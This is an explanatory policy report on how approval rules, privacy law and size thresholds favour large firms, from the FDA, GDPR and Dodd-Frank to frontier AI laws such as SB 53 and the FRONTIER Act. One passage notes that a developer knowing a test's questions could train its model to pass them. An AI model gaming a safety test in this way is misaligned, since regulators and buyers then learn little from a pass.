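The model contains no data, and Peltzman's figures give it little support. More confident buyers should have taken up new drugs faster after 1962, but an important new drug took about 0.1 percent of all prescriptions one year after its introduction both before and after the law changed. The law also restricted advertising, which may have hidden the effect. The benefit depends on buyers trusting the regulator and hearing about the results, and the three co-authors thought the FDA had lost some public trust by 2009. Even if they are right, approval can help the small companies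 that obtain it while preventing others from ever applying.

### Help for small applicants

Congress later adopted several measures that lower the cost of approval. In 1992 it began charging drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The FDA increased its reviewing staff by 60 percent and committed to deciding applications within ten months by 2002. A company with fewer than 500 employees pays no fee on its first application. The full fee was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. Hinton put the cost of convincing the FDA at around $1 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *"AI教父"辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), so the waiver would save less than half a percent of that. The faster reviews probably help small companies more, since a long delay can ruin a company with a single product, and Olson's finding is consistent with this.

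The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offers tax credits for clinical trials and seven years of exclusive sales to the first company that wins approval for a drug for a rare disease. Companies brought fewer than ten such drugs to market in the decade before the act and have introduced hundreds since, though advances in genetics probably explain some of the increase. The incentives are open to companies of any size, so large companies use them too. The tax credit does little at first for a startup with no taxable profit. The exclusivity goes to whichever company wins approval first, as it did to URL Pharma.

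A 1984 law did more for companies that make generic copies of brand-name drugs. Once a brand's patents and exclusive rights end, these companies only have to show that their product puts the same amount of the active ingredient into the bloodstream, without repeating the original trials. The study *Peltzman Revisited* found that when the government lowered barriers for generic manufacturers further in 2017, significantly more of them entered the market and prices fell. It estimated that easier entry discouraged some innovation but that consumers gained more than they lost.

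### Breast implants and scarce certifiers

In Europe, private certifiers called notified bodies check medical devices before sale. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hidden this from its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants. The European Union responded with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires more clinical evidence and surprise inspections, and made every certifier reapply for authorization. Surprise inspections address what PIP did, but the stricter evidence requirements, which cost most manufacturers more, would not have caught a company that lied about its materials.

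The regulation was to apply from May 2020, but legislators postponed it for a year because of the pandemic. When it took effect, only about twenty certifiers were authorized to work under it. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and certifiers had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. About 17,000 certificates from the old system were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. In March 2023 legislators extended the deadline again, to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules more broadly.

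Most European device manufacturers are small or medium-sized. In trade association surveys, small companies have reported more difficulty finding a certifier than large ones. Companies that want relief have a reason to answer such surveys pessimistically, and the surveys don't measure how many companies closed. The extensions, however, clearly favored established products. A device with an old certificate could stay on sale while its manufacturer waited, but a new device first needed a full certificate under the new rules. This helped companies of any size with existing products, but not those trying to enter the market.

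### From medicines to AI models

The main AI proposals differ in the same way as the 1938 and 1962 drug laws. OpenAI's blueprint resembles the 1938 law because a model can be released if reviewers miss their deadline. Amodei's proposal for an aviation-style agency that could block a release resembles the 1962 law. Legislators would have to create that power, as they did for the FDA. A Lawfare podcast with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require review before release.

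Companies that reviewers already know would probably have an advantage in AI too, and it could be larger than in medicines. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so reviewers would soon know each one's methods but not those of a new entrant. Fixed approval costs would also favor large companies. If approval cost $1 billion, as Hinton says it does for drugs, that would be about 1.5 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its August 2026 rate and twenty times the annual revenue of a startup with $50 million in sales. AI tests could be far cheaper than drug trials that follow patients for years, so the $1 billion figure may not apply.

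A shortage of qualified assessors also seems likely. Khan points out that most of the institutions meant to assess models under OpenAI's plan do not exist yet. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approving frontier models before release, lists several steps governments should take first. Europe's experience with devices suggests that if legislators set the deadline before the certifiers are ready, they will later extend it, and companies with models already on sale will benefit most.

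Other features of drug approval fit AI badly. A pill's formula stays the same after approval, but developers revise their models often. If each new version needed a $10 million review, a developer that released six versions a year would pay $60 million. The FDA also judges a drug against the illness it is meant to treat. It has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, each for a stated purpose, but a general chatbot has no such list of uses, so proof of effectiveness would mean little. Proposals for AI therefore concentrate on safety, which was all that the 1938 law required.

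The confidence argument is weaker for AI because Carpenter's model assumes that a company cannot predict the results of its tests. A developer that knows the test questions can train its AI model to answer them, and buyers would then learn very little from a pass. The worst dangers, such as an attack with a biological weapon, would also fall mostly on people who never bought the product, so customers' confidence is a poor guide to whether the public is safer. But the leading AI proposals do not offer the first approved company exclusive rights like those that kept URL Pharma's rivals off the market.

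## Why websites moved to large suppliers after the GDPR

A company can sell advertising software in Europe without the prior approval from a regulator that a drug maker needs. But its customers have to decide whether to trust it, because the GDPR makes them answer for some of what it does with people's data. This is another way a rule can favor large firms. Even if every supplier has the same duties and can afford to meet them, customers may drop the suppliers they know least and keep the well-known ones.

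When someone opens a news website, the browser usually contacts many other companies. One fills the advertising space, another counts visitors, and others supply videos or share buttons. Each receives the visitor's internet address, and many place a cookie, a small file that lets them recognize the same browser later. The GDPR treats internet addresses and cookie identifiers as personal data. Since May 25, 2018, regulators have been able to fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

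A website can't simply pass its legal risk under the GDPR to its suppliers, as Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020) explain in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*. It has to ask visitors for consent, tell them who receives their data and make sure its suppliers obey the law. If a supplier breaks the law and the website shares responsibility, visitors can sue the website for damages. In 2019 the European Court of Justice ruled that a website with a Facebook "Like" button shared responsibility with Facebook for part of the data collection.

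A website's choice can be written as a simple comparison. Let B be what a supplier earns the website in a year, c the cost of checking that supplier, p the chance that the supplier's conduct gets the website into legal trouble, and D the damage if it does. The website keeps the supplier if

B > pD + c

Suppose two advertising companies each earn a website €10,000 a year. Checking either one costs €1,000 in legal fees, and a lawsuit or fine would cost the website €200,000. The website's lawyer estimates the risk at 1 percent for Google and 5 percent for a small, unfamiliar company. Google then costs the website €3,000 a year in checks and expected damage, while the small company costs €11,000, more than it earns. The website drops the small company, which may be just as careful with data but has no affordable way to prove it. If the website had no liability for its suppliers, it would keep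 both.

The move toward large suppliers doesn't prove that liability caused it, because large suppliers may also earn websites more money. A large advertising network can probably find more buyers for a website's space, so a website that has to cut its list of suppliers for any reason might keep Google for the revenue.

### What 27,000 websites did

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, observed these choices directly. They took the 2,000 most visited websites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, leaving more than 27,000 after they removed duplicates and sites they could not load. Their software opened each homepage as if from France and recorded every outside company that the browser contacted. They did this once just before enforcement began on May 25, 2018, and 13 times between then and early December.

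The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), using each supplier's share of all connections between websites and suppliers because they had no sales data.

| | Just before enforcement | One week after | Early December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| HHI, all suppliers | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising suppliers per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
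| HHI, advertising suppliers | 348 | 436 | 367 |

In the first week the average website cut its suppliers by 15 percent, and concentration rose by 17 percent. About three quarters of the cut came within days of the deadline, so most websites seem to have waited until the last moment. By December both figures were back where they had started, except in advertising, which was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. (The December figures cover slightly fewer websites, whose advertising HHI had started at 345.)

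An HHI of 146 is extremely low, partly because the researchers put advertising, video, analytics and everything else into one market and counted each of Google's services as a separate supplier. Most individual categories, though not advertising, were already highly concentrated. Among companies that measure a website's audience, where Google Analytics dominates, the index rose from 4,116 to 4,355 in the first week. American authorities would look closely at a merger that had the same effect.

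Johnson and colleagues also looked at websites that had used both the leading supplier in a category and a competitor, and then dropped one. In advertising, 98.9 percent kept Google. In audience measurement, 93.5 percent kept Google Analytics, and in social media, 87.2 percent kept Facebook. When the researchers left out Google and Facebook, concentration among the remaining suppliers fell by 6 percent in the first week. So the gain went to those two companies and not to larger suppliers in general.

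Even Google and Facebook lost customers. The share of websites using Google's advertising platform fell from 62.8 to 57.2 percent, and the share using Facebook fell from 49.8 to 45.0 percent. But Google's share of all connections rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent, because the total fell faster than Google's own connections did. By these figures, Google lost about 5 percent of its connections, and all other suppliers together lost about 18 percent.

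These numbers don't measure prices or profits, though Johnson and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal analysis in which both companies' revenue grew faster than Europe's digital advertising market in 2018. The study, later published in Management Science as *Privacy and Market Concentration*, received funding from George Mason University's Program on Economics & Privacy and from the Marketing Science Institute, which has corporate members. The main result doesn't depend on this funding, since other researchers with different data found a change in the same direction.

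### Consent requests or liability

Before the GDPR, economists had predicted that privacy law would help large firms in a different way. If people must agree before a company can use their data, they may be more willing to say yes to a company they know, or to one that needs to ask only once for many services. A website also has to name every supplier in its consent request, so it might shorten the list and keep familiar names to get more people to consent.

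The data offer little support for this explanation. About 14 percent of the websites used a known tool for privacy notices or consent requests, and the HHI rose by 25 points both among these websites and among the rest. The percentage rise was larger with the tool (19.8 percent, against 16.5 percent without it) because that group started from a lower level. Johnson and colleagues also cite a survey of 1,000 popular European websites in August 2018, in which none listed its suppliers on the first screen of the request. Few visitors would have seen the names, so the names could hardly have changed their answers. Many websites also contacted their suppliers before the visitor had agreed to anything, which regulators later criticized as illegal.

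So the websites made the choice, not their visitors, and several details suggest that legal risk was a large part of the reason. Concentration rose by 19.3 percent among suppliers that probably handled personal data and by only 5.6 percent among the others. Websites with a few European visitors also cut about twice as many suppliers as websites whose visitors were nearly all European. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the fines depend on worldwide revenue. A company with €1 billion in worldwide revenue risks a fine of €40 million, which is 80 percent of its European revenue if it earns €50 million in Europe, but 4 percent if it earns all its revenue in Europe.

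In 2018 Google and Facebook had not joined the advertising industry's shared system for passing on visitors' consent choices, which made them harder for websites to use lawfully. Websites kept them anyway. They may have trusted these companies to survive a legal fight, or expected regulators to pursue Google before pursuing a local newspaper, or Google's advertising may have earned them too much to give up.

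A company that buys an AI model could face the same decision. Suppose a law makes hospitals pay for harm caused by the AI systems they use. A hospital that can't judge a startup's model for itself may choose one from a leading developer, even if both developers follow the same rules. The effect might be stronger than it was for websites. A website can drop two suppliers and keep twelve, but a hospital may need only one model, so a small difference in trust could decide which developer gets the contract.

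### The rebound and the missing fines

By December 2018 the average website had as many suppliers as before enforcement, but websites had restored only about a third of the connections they cut in the first week. Most of the rebound came from websites adding existing suppliers they had not used before. Suppliers per website had grown by about 6 percent in the year before enforcement, and if that growth had continued, it would explain about a fifth of the rebound. The spread of consent tools, which might have made websites confident enough to add suppliers, explains less than 2 percent.

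Johnson and colleagues suggest that a lack of enforcement may explain part of the rest. In 2018 European regulators fined no one in this industry. In a survey by the EU's central privacy body, 21 of 30 national authorities said they had too little staff, money or technical resources. The French regulator, CNIL, issued the first cookie fines in December 2020, two and a half years after the deadline, charging Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In July 2021 it fined the website of the newspaper Le Figaro €50,000. In the example, if the website thought only one violation in ten would have consequences, the small supplier's expected cost would fall from €11,000 to €2,000, and the website would return to that supplier.

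This explanation is a conjecture, because nobody observed what websites expected, but two later events fit it. In August 2020 the advertising industry's European association replaced its consent system, which forced participating websites to review their suppliers one by one. Between August and the end of October the average number of suppliers fell by 7 percent, and the HHI rose from about 162 to 186. CNIL then announced that it would enforce its cookie rules from April 1, 2021. Within four weeks around that date the number of suppliers fell by 3.6 percent, and the HHI rose from 179 to 190. Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group for either event, so other changes at the time may have contributed.

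If this explanation is right, the rebound of 2018 is not very reassuring. Concentration returned to its old level because websites went back to sharing visitors' data with as many companies as before, which the law was supposed to discourage. Stricter enforcement would then have protected privacy better but kept the market more concentrated. Advertising fits this explanation too. Regulators criticized it more than any other category, and it was the one large category where both the cut in data sharing and the higher concentration lasted.

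CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a paper the regulator prepared for a conference of economists, uses the enforcement gap to answer companies that complain about the cost of the law. It argues that high compliance costs and weak enforcement cannot exist in the same country at the same time. That seems too strong. A company can pay for a data protection officer, a lawyer and a new privacy policy, yet change little about how it handles data and still send visitors' data to dozens of suppliers.

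### The companies that sold compliance

Privacy-compliance suppliers, which help websites follow the law, were the only type to gain customers in the first week. Their use rose by 23 percent that week and had risen by 124 percent by December. The category was small, growing from fewer than 2 suppliers for every 100 websites to fewer than 4. A broader count that includes all kinds of consent tools rose from 9.5 to 17.1 percent of websites.

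This small market also became much more concentrated. Among the three companies that the researchers' main classification included, the HHI rose from 3,825 to 5,985. TrustArc's early lead did not seem to help it keep customers. Every website that had used both TrustArc and a competitor and later dropped one of them dropped TrustArc, though there were very few such websites.

Websites were a small part of the demand. Peukert and colleagues cite industry estimates that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, spent $7.8 billion preparing for the GDPR, or about $16 million each. These estimates don't show how much went to outside advisers and how much to the companies' own staff.

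### Google's share seen from California

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, the published version of their earlier paper, followed more than 110,000 websites from 12 months before the deadline to 6 months after. The year of earlier data let them allow for trends, which Johnson and colleagues could not do with a single scan before the deadline. They counted all of Google's services as one company, so their HHI started much higher, at 951. It rose by 16 points, or 1.7 percent. When they left Google out, they found no clear change among the other suppliers.

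Google's overall share rose from 29.7 percent to about 30 percent, while it served about 2.5 percent fewer websites. Its share grew most where its products depend on personal data.

| Type of service | Google's share before | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Audience analytics | 39.4% | +1.4 |
| Advertising | 27.1% | +0.4 |
| Hosting of website code and content | 70.6% | −0.4 |
| Video and audio players | 75.8% | −1.1 |

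Peukert and colleagues found that concentration rose by 1.7 percent, a tenth of the 17 percent that Johnson and colleagues found. The two studies counted Google's services differently, but the visitors' location probably also matters. Peukert and colleagues used records from computers in California, where the GDPR does not require websites to protect people, so their figures include only the changes that websites made for everybody. Websites did make such changes. Even those outside Europe without a European audience contacted 2.2 percent fewer suppliers, compared with 7.6 percent fewer at European websites with European audiences. But when Johnson and colleagues visited the same websites as an American and as a French user three months after the deadline, the American user encountered 1.4 more suppliers on average. The 17 percent figure is therefore the better guide to the GDPR's effect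 on the people it protects.

The studies disagree about how long the privacy gain lasted. Johnson and colleagues found that suppliers using cookies came back along with the others. Peukert and colleagues found that the number of suppliers using cookies stayed lower, at least among websites with some connection to Europe. They note that Apple and Firefox began blocking many of these cookies in the autumn of 2018, so websites and suppliers may have changed their methods for reasons other than the law.

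Google is first on the paper's list of the five companies whose market shares grew most, and three of the other four sell security or consent services.

### Apps that left and apps that never came

The GDPR may also have reduced the number of products available. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, collected data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. The number of available apps rose to 2.8 million at the end of 2017 and then fell by almost a third within a year. The number of new apps each quarter fell by 47 percent.

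They argue that losing existing apps does less harm than losing new ones. A developer who already has an app knows how many people use it, and will remove it if the revenue doesn't justify the cost of compliance. Most apps removed for this reason have few users, so the public loses little. A developer with a new idea has to guess how many people will use it. If nobody can predict which apps will succeed, a law that discourages half of all new apps also prevents about half of future successes.

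After the GDPR took effect, the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization, reports that the number of successful newcomers fell by more than 40 percent. Janßen and colleagues estimate that if so few new apps kept appearing, the benefit people get from apps would eventually fall by about a third. The apps that did appear had more users on average, as one would expect if only the more promising ideas were still worth the cost.

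In an October 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. Administrative work was the most common complaint, at 85 percent, and 36 percent said they did not know the details of the law well enough. One developer had withdrawn several small apps because the legal situation was unclear. The survey covered only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect.

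CNIL objects that the study really measures what Google did. Google decides which apps stay in its store, and it can remove them for its own reasons or enforce the law more strictly than a regulator would. Janßen and colleagues reply that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google doesn't control.

That reply is fairly convincing for new apps but does not cover the million that disappeared, because Janßen and colleagues show only arrivals for Apple. The timing is also a problem, because the number of new apps had begun to fall in both stores by late 2017, before the law took effect. Developers may have been preparing for it, as Janßen and colleagues think, but worldwide app stores that already held millions of apps may also have been reaching their limits. Since the GDPR can apply to developers anywhere, the researchers had no clear group of unaffected apps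 to compare. The survey is the best evidence that the law had some effect, and it suggests that the effect was smaller than the fall in the store's total.

Even if CNIL is right about the removals, they are relevant to who gains. The owner of an app store had the power to decide what compliance meant for hundreds of thousands of small developers, and that owner is one of the largest companies the law was meant to restrain.

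### Profits, data and small firms

Studies of companies outside advertising give a milder picture. According to CNIL, the economists Frey and Presidente found that the GDPR reduced European technology companies' profits by 2.1 percent, but their sales did not fall. In an earlier draft, written with a third economist, they found that small technology companies' profits had fallen by almost twice the average for all companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

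Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. The European companies reduced the data they stored by 26 percent relative to the American ones, and the researchers calculated that the law had acted like a 20 percent increase in the cost of data. Unlike the fixed cost of an audit, this cost grows with the amount of data a company uses, so it would affect companies that depend heavily on data the most, whatever their size.

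Large companies may have an advantage under the GDPR because they can collect data from their own customers without sharing it with anyone. The economist Philippe Aghion made this point at CNIL's conference in May 2025, citing Jean Tirole's argument that limits on storing and using data favor large companies for this reason. A search engine that also owns a video site and an advertising network can combine what it learns from each. A small advertising company has to get the same information from other people's websites, and the GDPR made those websites more careful about supplying it.

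Other researchers found little or no harm. CNIL reports that Lefrere and colleagues compared European and American websites that publish content and found no negative effect on the European ones. It also cites Cao and colleagues, who found that American financial companies benefited operationally from complying, perhaps because the law made them organize their data. Even in the study by Johnson and colleagues, social media suppliers were 3.6 percent less concentrated in December 2018 than before the deadline.

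CNIL's *Event "GDPR"* (2025), the regulator's summary of the conference, concludes that the law has had various economic effects but has not done substantial and lasting harm to the market. The economist Alessandro Acquisti said there that the law's effect on concentration seemed to be short-lived, citing ongoing research with Lefrere and a third colleague. CNIL enforces the GDPR and has an interest in a favorable conclusion, but Johnson and colleagues also found that the overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

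### What the studies could not count

CNIL's warnings about method are sound, even if one doubts its conclusions. Most studies of the GDPR examine online advertising, where companies depend on personal data far more than a furniture maker or a plumber does, so their results exaggerate the cost to the whole economy. Most also cover only the first months, when companies were still unsure what regulators wanted. Data on small companies are often unavailable, which makes it hard to tell whether they lost. Andrea Renda, a policy researcher at the conference, compared the field to a man who searches only under the lamp post because the light is better there.

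The largest gap in the evidence is still the public's gain in privacy, which companies' accounts do not record. CNIL cites a 2021 study that valued more control over personal data at £1.1 billion a year for British consumers. Such figures usually come from asking people what they would pay, and people's answers often differ from what they do. The study also did not measure what the GDPR had achieved. Nobody has yet compared a reliable figure of this kind with the losses of small suppliers and the apps that developers never released.

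## Size thresholds and the firms just below them

Most of the GDPR's duties apply to a lone app developer as well as to Google. Many other laws exempt firms below a threshold of size, spending or computing. The main reason is that compliance has fixed costs, which take a far larger share of a small firm's revenue. Thresholds also let officials spend their limited time on the largest firms, which can usually do the most damage. A numerical threshold is also easy to apply, because a company can check its own accounts to see whether it has to comply.

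Legislators often have little evidence for the size thresholds they choose. *Regulatory Tripwires*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that Congress never clearly explained why closer supervision of banks should start at $50 billion in assets. It attributes the $10 billion threshold for the cap on debit card fees to a compromise that won votes. The center often criticizes regulation, but Coffee shared its doubts about the $50 billion figure.

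### When growth does not pay

Suppose a law makes every AI company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue publish a safety plan and hire an auditor, at a cost of $5 million a year. Before that cost, one company makes 10 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue. At exactly $500 million in revenue, it earns $50 million and has no new duties. At $510 million, it earns $51 million before the cost and $46 million after it. Its profit doesn't return to $50 million until its revenue reaches $550 million.

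In general, let T be the threshold, K the yearly cost of the duties and m the profit on each extra dollar of revenue. Growing from T to a revenue of R brings in m(R − T) and costs K, so growth pays only when

R > T + K/m

Here K/m is $5 million divided by 0.10, or $50 million, so a company with revenue between $500 million and $550 million makes less profit than it would at $500 million. A company that would otherwise have $520 million in revenue makes $3 million more profit by turning customers away and staying at $500 million.

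The range is wider if additional sales are less profitable than earlier ones, as they often are. If each dollar above $500 million brings in only 2 cents of profit, growth doesn't pay until revenue reaches $750 million. Faster-growing companies also get through the range sooner. A company growing 2 percent a year would need almost five years to get from $500 million to $550 million, while one growing 50 percent a year would need less than three months. The threshold is therefore more likely to hold back a slow-growing software company than a successful AI startup. The formula is also of little use for a startup that deliberately loses money to win customers.

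Companies far above the $500 million threshold also pay the $5 million, but they gain if a rival stops growing to stay exempt. An exemption meant for small firms can therefore protect the largest ones.

### What banks gave up to stay small

Economists can use this behavior to estimate K. If a rule that starts at $10 billion in assets costs a bank nothing, the number of banks just below $10 billion should fit the general pattern of bank sizes. An unusual cluster there, which economists call bunching, suggests that banks gave up growth to avoid the rule. The larger the cluster, the more the rule probably costs.

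Alvero, Ando and Xiao applied this method to Dodd-Frank in *Watch what they do, not what they say* (2021). Under the act, a bank that passed $10 billion in assets had to run yearly stress tests, accept the cap on debit card fees, report to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and set up a risk committee with independent directors. Above $50 billion it also faced stricter capital and liquidity requirements, more stress tests and a yearly plan for how it could be wound down in an orderly way if it failed. After 2010 many banks stayed just below these two thresholds. They had not done so before the act, and they did not cluster below $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new rules began.

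The economists then built a model in which some banks attract deposits more easily than others and regulation works like a tax on profits that jumps at each threshold. The tax rates that best explained the actual sizes of banks were 0.41 percent of annual profits at $10 billion and another 0.11 percent at $50 billion. A $50 billion bank, which typically earned 1.6 percent of its assets a year, therefore paid

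$50 billion × 1.6% × 0.52% = $4.16 million a year

The $4.16 million is roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers. Almost four fifths of it comes from the rules that start at $10 billion, although ICLE attributes all of it to the $50 billion threshold. By the same arithmetic, a $10 billion bank paid about $656,000.

Banks' own survey estimates were usually much larger, and Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks exaggerate to win lighter rules. Studies of banks' accounts usually found almost no increase in costs, but they miss banks that avoided the costs by staying small. When Congress loosened the rules in 2018, the clusters of banks below the old thresholds shrank, which supports the view that the rules had caused them.

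In simulations with the same model, banks with more than $50 billion in assets had a larger market share with Dodd-Frank's costs than without them, even though they faced the strictest rules. In the simulations with those costs, medium-sized banks also held back their growth, and fewer small banks opened. The costs are modest and explain only a small part of the fall in banks' market values after the crisis.

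Kairong Xiao, one of the three economists, also studied stock-market thresholds with Michael Ewens and Ting Xu. Many American disclosure rules depend on the value of a company's publicly held shares. For example, a company below the $75 million limit needs no audit of its internal controls. Xiao, Ewens and Xu found companies bunching below several such limits. They estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company about 4.1 percent of its market value, but concluded that these costs explain only a small part of the decline in the number of listed companies. The 4.1 percent is not comparable with the 0.41 percent for banks, which is a share of yearly profits.

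Bunching reveals only the cost that begins at the threshold. A duty that applies to firms of every size produces no cluster, however expensive it is. If a rule also helps the firm, perhaps by reassuring its investors, the estimate shows the cost minus that benefit. Four duties start together at $10 billion, and the method can't separate their costs. It also doesn't measure what the public gains.

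The estimates may also be too low for some banks. ICLE argues that they omit the revenue banks lose to the cap on debit card fees. In principle they include it, since a bank deciding whether to grow past $10 billion would consider the lost fees. But fees at large banks fell by about 22 cents per transaction, so a bank whose customers make 10 million debit card purchases a year would lose about $2.2 million, more than three times the $656,000 estimate. Banks that planned to grow far beyond $10 billion, or passed it in a merger, would have accepted that loss rather than stay just below the threshold.

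This method will not work for frontier AI soon, because five or so laboratories are too few to form a pattern of sizes.

### Computing, revenue and spending

American lawmakers have tried three kinds of test for AI developers, based on training computation, revenue and spending. California's law, New York's law and two federal proposals apply only to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations to train. They then use revenue, or revenue and spending, to decide which of these developers face heavier duties.

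California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Hochul had signed on the condition that legislators would amend the act, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from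 $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft would cover a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. A laboratory with lower revenue would have none of the draft's frontier duties, whatever it had trained. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the revenue threshold for requiring a safety framework and outside audits would be $500 million.

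On July 23 the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same effort. It bases its tiers on both revenue and spending. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In early September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

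| Text | Status | Who has any duties | Who has heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Those with more than $500 million in revenue last year |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The same | The same |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | The same, if revenue exceeds $50 million | Those with more than $500 million in revenue |
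| FRONTIER Act | House bill, as introduced in July 2026 | The same as in California | Two higher tiers, each with a revenue test and a spending test |

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes the bill's requirements as tiered by developer size. A company in a higher tier also has the duties of every tier below it.

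| Tier | Test | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register and pay a fee; report regularly on risks from its own use of its models |
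| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed private auditor to assess continuously whether its safety measures are adequate |

The revenue tests are lower than they look because they cover three years, so a developer that averages $17 million a year passes the $50 million test. But a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to enter a tier, so low revenue can keep it out however much it spends. Emergency orders to restrict a dangerous model could apply to developers in all three tiers.

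The choice of test changes who has to do what. Suppose four companies have each trained a model above 10²⁶ operations.

| Company | Revenue last year | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | California, and New York as amended | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | $15 million | $2 billion | Lighter duties | None | Lowest tier |
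| B | $200 million | $300 million | $3 billion | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Middle tier |
| C | $800 million | $1.8 billion | $600 million | Heavier duties | Heavier duties | Lowest tier |
| D | $20 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion | Heavier duties | Heavier duties | Top tier |

Company C could be an established software company that trains a model as a sideline, yet the state laws treat it more strictly than company B, which spends five times as much on AI. The FRONTIER Act is stricter with B, which seems to better match the danger the bill is meant to address. Company A avoids the heavier duties everywhere because it earns so little, although it has $2 billion from investors to spend. New York's original test would probably have covered all four companies.

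The incentive to stay below these thresholds is probably weak. If the middle tier cost $5 million a year, a laboratory spending $330 million a year on AI would have to hold back its research to save about 1.5 percent of that spending.

### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Every two years the official would have to consider whether an increase was warranted.

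A good reason to allow raising the threshold is that inflation and cheaper computing bring smaller companies over a fixed one even if they become no more dangerous. ICLE gives the example of the $10,000 limit above which American banks must report cash transactions. Congress set it in 1970, and the equivalent today would be more than $80,000, so banks file many reports of little use. Small developers may also prefer a law that an agency cannot extend to them without a vote in Congress.

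Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations were as dangerous as today's best models, the official could not bring its developer under the act. The bill requires the official to set thresholds that include developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to account for more efficient algorithms, but it does not let the official lower the computing threshold.

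California's legislators also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, states might not be able to pass that legislation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how companies use AI.

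Under an upward-only rule, companies just above a threshold also have a strong reason to lobby for an increase, and the official could never lower the threshold in response. As with the 2018 increase for banks, the gain would probably go to medium-sized companies, since the leading laboratories are far above every threshold.

### Ways around the tests

A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the computing threshold. This becomes compliance arbitrage if the developer makes up for the lost capability in a way the law doesn't count.

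A developer could avoid the threshold by training a model in stages, for example by using 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 4 × 10²⁵ to improve the model afterward, so that neither stage passes it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) prevents this by adding the stages together, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁶. Read strictly, its wording might also make a startup a frontier developer for slightly adjusting another company's frontier model, though only in the lowest tier.

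Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a large one, is harder to stop. The smaller model can keep much of the large model's ability and need far fewer operations. A laboratory that distills its own frontier model still has duties for the original, but a different company that distills it using answers bought from the laboratory may have none.

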